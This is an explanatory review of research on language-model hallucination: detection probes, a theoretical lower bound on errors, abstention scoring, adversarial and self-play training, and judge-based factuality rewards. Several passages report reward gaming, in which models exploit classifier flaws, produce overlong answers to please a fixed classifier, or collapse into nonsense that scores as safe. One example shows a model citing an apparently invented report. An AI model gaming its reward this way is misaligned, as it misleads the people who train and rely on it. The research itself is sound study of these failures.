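A probe attached to one model also worked on another model's text, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the labels and does not depend on access to the generator's internal state. A developer could therefore train such a detector once and use it to filter the output of several models, but would have to run an extra model over each text.

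On long factual answers, the stronger probe catches 72% of invented details at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. If an answer contains 100 details and 20 are invented, the probe catches about 14 of the 20 and also flags 8 genuine ones. Some errors involve no invented detail. "Mount Everest stands on the border of Nepal and India" is false, but the mountain and both countries exist. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their labels cover such errors poorly.

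### A lower bound on errors

Better labels cannot help if the training data contain no information about the answer. Kalai and colleagues make this precise with a theorem that links generating text to classifying it. It concerns a base model, meaning a model after its initial training on a corpus and before any later training, and it assumes that the training distribution contains only valid responses. For any such model,

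err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − (max_c |V_c|) / (min_c |E_c|) − δ

The terms have these meanings:

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that its response to a random prompt is an error.
- V_c and E_c are the valid and the erroneous plausible responses to a prompt c, and |V_c| and |E_c| are their numbers. The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses to any prompt by the smallest number of erroneous ones.
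- err_iiv is the error rate on a test that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test examples are valid responses from the training distribution, and half are wrong responses drawn evenly from E_c for a random prompt. The model serves as the classifier, and a response counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 / min_c |E_c|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between two probabilities: that a response from the model lies above the threshold, and that a response from the training distribution does.

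For a single prompt, 2 × err_iiv equals the share of training responses below the threshold plus the share of wrong responses above it. Each wrong response above the threshold has a model probability of more than 1/|E|, so these responses' share of E is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of training responses below the threshold exceeds the share of the model's own responses below it by at most δ. The model's responses below the threshold are either errors or valid, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding these bounds gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the theorem rearranged.

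A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The ratio of valid to wrong responses is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The invented models below answer birthday questions, and the training distribution always gives the right date.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no birthdays and guesses every date equally often | 50% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
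| Knows 80% of birthdays and guesses the rest | 10% | 0% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Knows 80% of birthdays and answers "I don't know" to the rest | 10% | 20% | Below 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as wrong, including the half of the test dates that are valid.

Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after initial training. If the model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its training loss, so training tends to remove the mismatch. They reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

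The theorem uses the model itself as the classifier, so it does not directly limit a separate filter. But a separate filter still cannot do better than chance on facts without a pattern unless it has information about them. Suppose neither the model nor the filter has any information about a person's birthday. If the model proposes 16 different dates, the right one is among them 4.4% of the time. The filter can prefer dates that sound natural, resemble the corpus or look like true statements about other people, but none of these qualities is related to this person's birthday. Whichever date it chooses has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Training the filter on more examples of other people's birthdays would not improve these odds, but letting it look up the date would solve the problem.

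Negative examples made by altering facts, and labels that mark whether a statement is correct, are most useful when the language model or the classifier has the relevant knowledge but the language model does not always use it.

### Declining to answer

The third model in the table makes no errors because it declines to answer when it lacks the answer. Its δ is large, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues stress that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers or a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Under their theorem, errors are unavoidable only for models that stay calibrated to their training text.

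A classifier that cannot identify the right date can still detect that the model is guessing. Detecting a guess is easier because guessing may leave a trace in the model's internal activity even when the individual fact follows no pattern. When the classifier detects a guess, it is most useful if it returns none of the candidate dates.

Whether declining to answer is worthwhile depends on how developers count mistakes. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t. A right answer would earn one point, declining would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.5 points on average, while one with an 80% chance loses 1 point.

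Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer the short factual questions in SimpleQA and stopped it with an "I don't know" whenever a probe's score rose above a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but a meaningful reduction in false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider this too large a loss for practical use.

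For 1,000 questions, these figures mean roughly 800 attempts, with at most 240 right answers and at least 560 wrong ones. If each error carried a penalty of one point, a probe that blocked 120 right answers would be worthwhile if it also blocked more than 120 wrong ones. With a penalty of 9 points, blocking 14 wrong answers would be enough. With no penalty, the probe could only lower the model's score.

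## Feeding the classifier's verdict back into training

A filter has to catch the same kinds of error at every request, because the language model behind it does not change. Developers can instead use the classifier's score to train the model, so that it writes fewer low-scoring texts in the first place. The training runs in a loop:

1. The model writes continuations for a batch of prefixes.
2. The classifier scores them, usually in comparison with the original continuations.
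3. An update makes high-scoring continuations more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The classifier trains on the new continuations as negative examples, and the loop starts again.

Baidu did not use this loop for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

Most versions of the third step also penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, build on a known result about such training. If the update finds the best trade-off between score and drift, the model's new probability for a text y is

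P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(s(y) / β)

Here s(y) is the classifier's score and β is the penalty weight. Resampling with λ = 1/β produces the same distribution, so training builds the filter and its mistakes into the model. If s is the ideal log-odds and β is 1, the new model matches the text the classifier treats as original and becomes exactly as accurate as that text. A developer may therefore improve accuracy by choosing more accurate originals, provided the score responds to errors and not only to style.

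### Early adversarial text generators

Adversarial training first succeeded with images. A small change to a pixel causes a small change in the classifier's score, so a program can calculate how to adjust the generator. Words cannot be changed by small amounts in this way, so from 2017 onwards many researchers turned to reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. But a single score for a whole sentence does not show which word lowered it.

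The generators also tended to repeat a few safe sentences, a failure known as mode collapse. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that the usual tests didn't detect this. On one common measure, a generator that only repeated a single good sentence would get a perfect score.

Caccia and colleagues compared published results on an artificial task in which a small network with random settings produces the training text. Because the network is known, a program can calculate how likely it would be to produce any given output. On a scale where lower is better, four adversarial generators scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary language model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1 but 5.50 at 0.4, so lowering the temperature improved the score more than adversarial training did. When Caccia and colleagues measured quality and variety together, the ordinary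 model matched or beat the adversarial ones at every setting, with a sixth as many tuning trials as their own adversarial generator. Neither measure tests whether the text is true. At a temperature of zero, their news model always wrote the same fluent sentence about a company's share price.

Training was also slow. *InitialGAN* (2022) notes that these generators have to produce text one token at a time during training, which limited their use on large data sets.

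Current methods start from a large pretrained model that already writes fluently, so it does not have to learn grammar from the classifier's score, but the starting point still affects the result. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, using only its written answers. Before the adversarial stage, the small model practised on GPT-5-Chat's answers while the classifier learned to tell the two models' answers apart. Skipping the small model's practice lowered its final score from a GPT-4o judge from 50.8 to 49.7. The researchers think the classifier could then tell the answers apart too easily to give useful feedback. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes this warm-up as a requirement.

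### Preferring reference answers to one's own

Chen, Deng and colleagues removed the separate classifier in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). In each round of their method, SPIN, the current model answers a set of prompts, and a new version trains to prefer the reference answers to those. For a prompt x with reference answer y and the model's own answer y′, the loss is

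loss = log(1 + e^(−z))

z = λ log[P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)] − λ log[P_new(y′ | x) / P_old(y′ | x)]

The quantity λ log(P_new / P_old) replaces the classifier's score. At the start of a round, the new and old versions of the model are identical, so z is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With λ = 1, doubling the probability of the reference answer and halving the probability of the model's own answer lowers the loss to 0.22. The new version then generates the negative examples for the next round.

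Chen and colleagues proved that a model which fully minimised this loss would satisfy

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × (P_reference(y | x) / P_old(y | x))^(1/λ)

With λ = 1, the model would match the reference answers in a single round. The experiments used λ = 0.1 in the early rounds and λ = 5 in the last. If a misconception appears in 60% of reference answers and 50% of the model's, fully minimising the loss would raise the model's share to 98% with λ = 0.1 and to 52% with λ = 5. Actual training stops well short of the minimum, but a strong update could in principle make a model repeat an error more often than it appears in the reference answers.

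The reference answers come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its creators generated with OpenAI's models, although the paper calls the answers human. SPIN therefore taught a 7-billion-parameter model to write less like itself and more like a stronger chatbot. The table gives the model's scores on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, MMLU's exam questions in many subjects, and school mathematics.

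| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 43.7 | 60.9 | 26.8 |
| After round 1 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 35.1 |
| After round 2 | 55.2 | 59.3 | 35.8 |
| After round 3 | 54.9 | 59.9 | 38.1 |
| After round 4 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 39.0 |

TruthfulQA rose by 11 points in two rounds and then stopped, while MMLU fell slightly. The density ratio plausibly explains the gain, since a stronger chatbot probably repeats fewer misconceptions than the small model, and labeling answers by origin therefore penalizes misconceptions. The training added little of the knowledge that MMLU's exam questions test. Another pass of ordinary training on the same kind of answers left TruthfulQA at 44.4, so the gain came from the contrast with the model's own answers.

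SPIN also raised the model's TruthfulQA score as much as training on quality labels did. The same starting model reached 55.2 after training on about 62,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked. Training on those pairs after SPIN raised the score to 60.1, so the rankings seem to contain information that SPIN's origin labels lack.

This version of TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to listed true answers compared with listed false ones. It does not check what the model writes, and the published examples are mixed. An early version of the model gave exact, probably invented percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking when asked how people in Southampton commute. One round later, the model described the options in general terms.

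Another prompt is about how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The reference answer consists of a disclaimer about recent data and a pointer to official statistics, with no figures. After three rounds, the model had learned to open with a similar disclaimer, but it then cited a 2019 PwC report, with projected growth of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the region. Chen and colleagues do not check whether the report exists.

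### Training the classifier alongside the model

Chi and colleagues kept a separate classifier and updated it throughout training. It starts as a copy of the small model with one extra output, D, and its loss for each pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(D(GPT-5-Chat's answer) − D(small model's answer))

If GPT-5-Chat's answer scores 2 points higher than the small model's, the classifier's loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The small model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Replacing this loss with ordinary cross-entropy, the kind Baidu used, lowered the final GPT-4o score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 48.9 to 47.9. Training the model only to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers gave 47.5.

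The largest of the small models, with 14 billion parameters, scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after imitation and 52.1 after adversarial training. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. In almost every comparison, human annotators also preferred the adversarially trained models more than half the time.

Chi and colleagues report no separate measure of factual accuracy. GPT-4o gave each answer a single score covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. After adversarial training, the 14-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 439 tokens, a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's. Some of the gain in its score may therefore reflect extra detail, whether or not that detail was correct.

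Cai and colleagues trained a single model as both writer and critic. The writer produces an answer, and the critic reasons about that answer and an expert's before deciding which is the expert's. The critic earns a reward for choosing correctly, and the writer earns one when the critic picks the writer's answer instead. Both can earn a partial reward if the critic declares a tie. When the critic did not have the expert's answer for comparison, it had to guess once the writer's answers were good, and training became unstable.

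Accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 on mathematics problems, compared with the best other methods that didn't use an answer checker. The share of the model's poems that GPT-5 preferred to an expert's rose by 19.1 points. None of these tasks tests factual claims in prose, but the puzzle shows how origin labels can improve correctness. The goal is to combine four numbers to make 24, and the critic can do the arithmetic. If one answer makes 24 and the other makes 23, the wrong one almost certainly came from the model. The model can therefore fool the critic reliably only by solving the puzzle, but a critic can check few factual claims this easily without looking them up.

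### High scores without accuracy

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Best-of-n may select an overrated text if the batch happens to contain one, but training can make such texts common. If a flaw appears in one output in 5,000 and wrongly raises the log-odds by 12, the formula for the ideal update with β = 1 raises its share from 0.02% to 97%. A weaker penalty for drift would raise the share further, and Chi and colleagues set theirs to only 0.001.

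They also tested what happens when the classifier stops learning. They trained a small model on GPT-5-Chat's answers, trained a classifier to tell the two models' answers apart, and then used that classifier as a fixed reward. After about 300 updates, the small model was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. The fixed classifier had probably seen few answers that long in training, so it had not learned to score them low. The problem did not appear in thousands of updates when the classifier kept training on the model's latest answers.

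Continual retraining can also make the classifier stop detecting old faults, and the model can then cycle through patterns that got past it before. Cai and colleagues therefore store all past answers and mix them into the critic's training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds older comparisons to Chi and colleagues' method for a similar purpose. It also shows that the reward depends on which of the model's outputs serve as negative examples.

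Training on the classifier's verdict does not remove falsehoods that the classifier cannot detect. If GPT-5-Chat gives a date that neither the small model nor the classifier has learned, a wrong date resembles GPT-5-Chat's answer more than "I don't know" does. The training can therefore reward guessing, as re-ranking can. A larger classifier might have learned more dates, but Chi and colleagues found no benefit from size. Using a 7-billion-parameter classifier to train a 3-billion-parameter model lowered the trained model's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

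### Rewarding quality and factuality separately

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta ran the experiment that best separates the two effects. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, they continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They split a document into a prefix and the next 128 tokens, and the model wrote 16 continuations of the prefix. A stronger model judged the candidates, and the update made the best one more likely and the worst one less likely.

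The candidates can also include the original continuation and a stronger model's rewrite of it. These help most early in training, when the model's own attempts are poor, and the judge chooses them less often as training goes on. The main safety experiment added the original continuation to the model's 16 attempts, while the quality and factuality experiments used only the attempts.

Tan and colleagues used three kinds of judge:

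- **Quality:** OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B compares two continuations and picks the more coherent. If both are coherent, it picks the one that is more factual and otherwise better. It compares every pair among the 16, which takes 120 comparisons.
- **Factuality:** The same model checks each continuation against the original, which it assumes to be accurate, and against its own knowledge. A continuation earns 1 point if it has no factual error, 0.5 for a possible error and 0 for a definite one. The training adds these points to the quality score.
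- **Quality and safety:** A Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to prefer original continuations to versions that a larger model had deliberately spoiled with factual errors or unsafe content. It also learned to label text as safe or unsafe. It began near chance on both tasks and ended above 90%.

The judge trained on spoiled text comes closest to an origin classifier, but its negative examples are altered originals, not the small model's own writing.

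In the table, the quality figure is the share of comparisons won against the starting model. The repetition figure comes from a similar comparison of which text repeats itself less. The factuality and safety scores are averages over several tests.

| Training | Quality | Less repetition | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 50.1 | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| More ordinary training | 49.0 | 49.4 | 44.0 | 76.9 |
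| Reward for quality | 86.3 | 87.9 | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Reward for quality and factuality | 84.0 | 81.4 | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Reward for quality and safety | 73.6 | 73.9 | 38.0 | 91.1 |

Rewarding quality alone made the text much better and far less repetitive, but did not improve factuality over ordinary training. Raising factuality required the factuality judge, even though the quality judge had instructions to prefer the more factual of two coherent texts. Perhaps such a small model wrote so much incoherent text that coherence decided most comparisons.

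Factuality rose from 42.3 in the starting model to 57.6, and safety rose from 76.9 to 91.1. The published gains of 36.2% and 18.5% are relative to those starting scores. Compared with more ordinary training, the relative gain in factuality is about 31%.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. To save time, Tan and colleagues compared each continuation only with the original, instead of with all the others. With eight attempts per prefix, this weaker quality signal cut the quality score from 83.1 to 64.2 but lowered factuality only from 56.9 to 55.7.

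The safety experiment comes closest to testing the judge trained on spoiled text. Factuality fell to 38.0, compared with 40.8 after ordinary training on the same documents. This is weak evidence against such judges, because the reward also included safety and the documents were selected for unsafe content. A separate experiment used this judge to reward quality alone, but Tan and colleagues don't report its factuality score.

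### How much the factuality score means

The gain from the factuality judge is real but probably smaller than the average suggests, because GPT-OSS-120B supplied both the reward and most of the test scores. On unseen web text, scored by the same judge with the same instructions as in training, the score rose from 35.4 after ordinary training to 63.5. The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, which needs no judge because the model chooses among listed answers. Scores on its two versions rose from 21.5 to 27.7 and from 35.5 to 42.5.

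The judge's standards are also uncertain. In a sample of 200 original continuations, judged without a reference text, GPT-OSS-120B found definite errors in 21% and GPT-4o in 2%. Tan and colleagues concluded that judges did better when they could see the original, and used it as a reference throughout. But the resulting scores mix factual accuracy with consistency with the source. If a fictional character arrives in May in the original and the model writes June, the judge may count an error even though neither month is a real-world fact.

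Vaguer text could also account for part of the gain. In several of the tests, the judge had instructions not to penalise an answer for being generic or leaving out details, and Tan and colleagues do not count true claims. The model's MMLU score rose only from 26.4 to 27.9, and guessing among four options would score 25. The factuality average is also a poor measure of knowledge. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 66.4 on MMLU, but its factuality average was only 26.3, well below that of the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

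In their safety tests, when the small model was trained on its own continuations without any judge, its output collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols. It won 2% of the quality comparisons but scored 99.5% for safety, because nonsense is rarely offensive. Rewarding safety alone could produce the same result, which is one reason to reward quality as well.

### Teaching the model to judge its own answers

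In another part of the study, Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to solve a mathematics problem, criticise its own solution and state its confidence in the answer. Each answer was labelled 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the reward for the confidence fell by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the label. The penalty for a wrong answer was therefore 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%.

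A model trained only to give correct answers, which had to estimate its confidence when asked, averaged 78.0% accuracy over five tests. Training for confidence as well brought the average to 79.1%. The difference was larger when the models made several attempts at each question and answered only if their highest confidence was at least 75%. On difficult science questions, which were not part of the training, the model without confidence training answered almost everything, getting 54% of all questions right and 45% wrong. The model with confidence training got 48% right and about 20% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. It gave about 6 fewer correct answers and 25 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right one does good.
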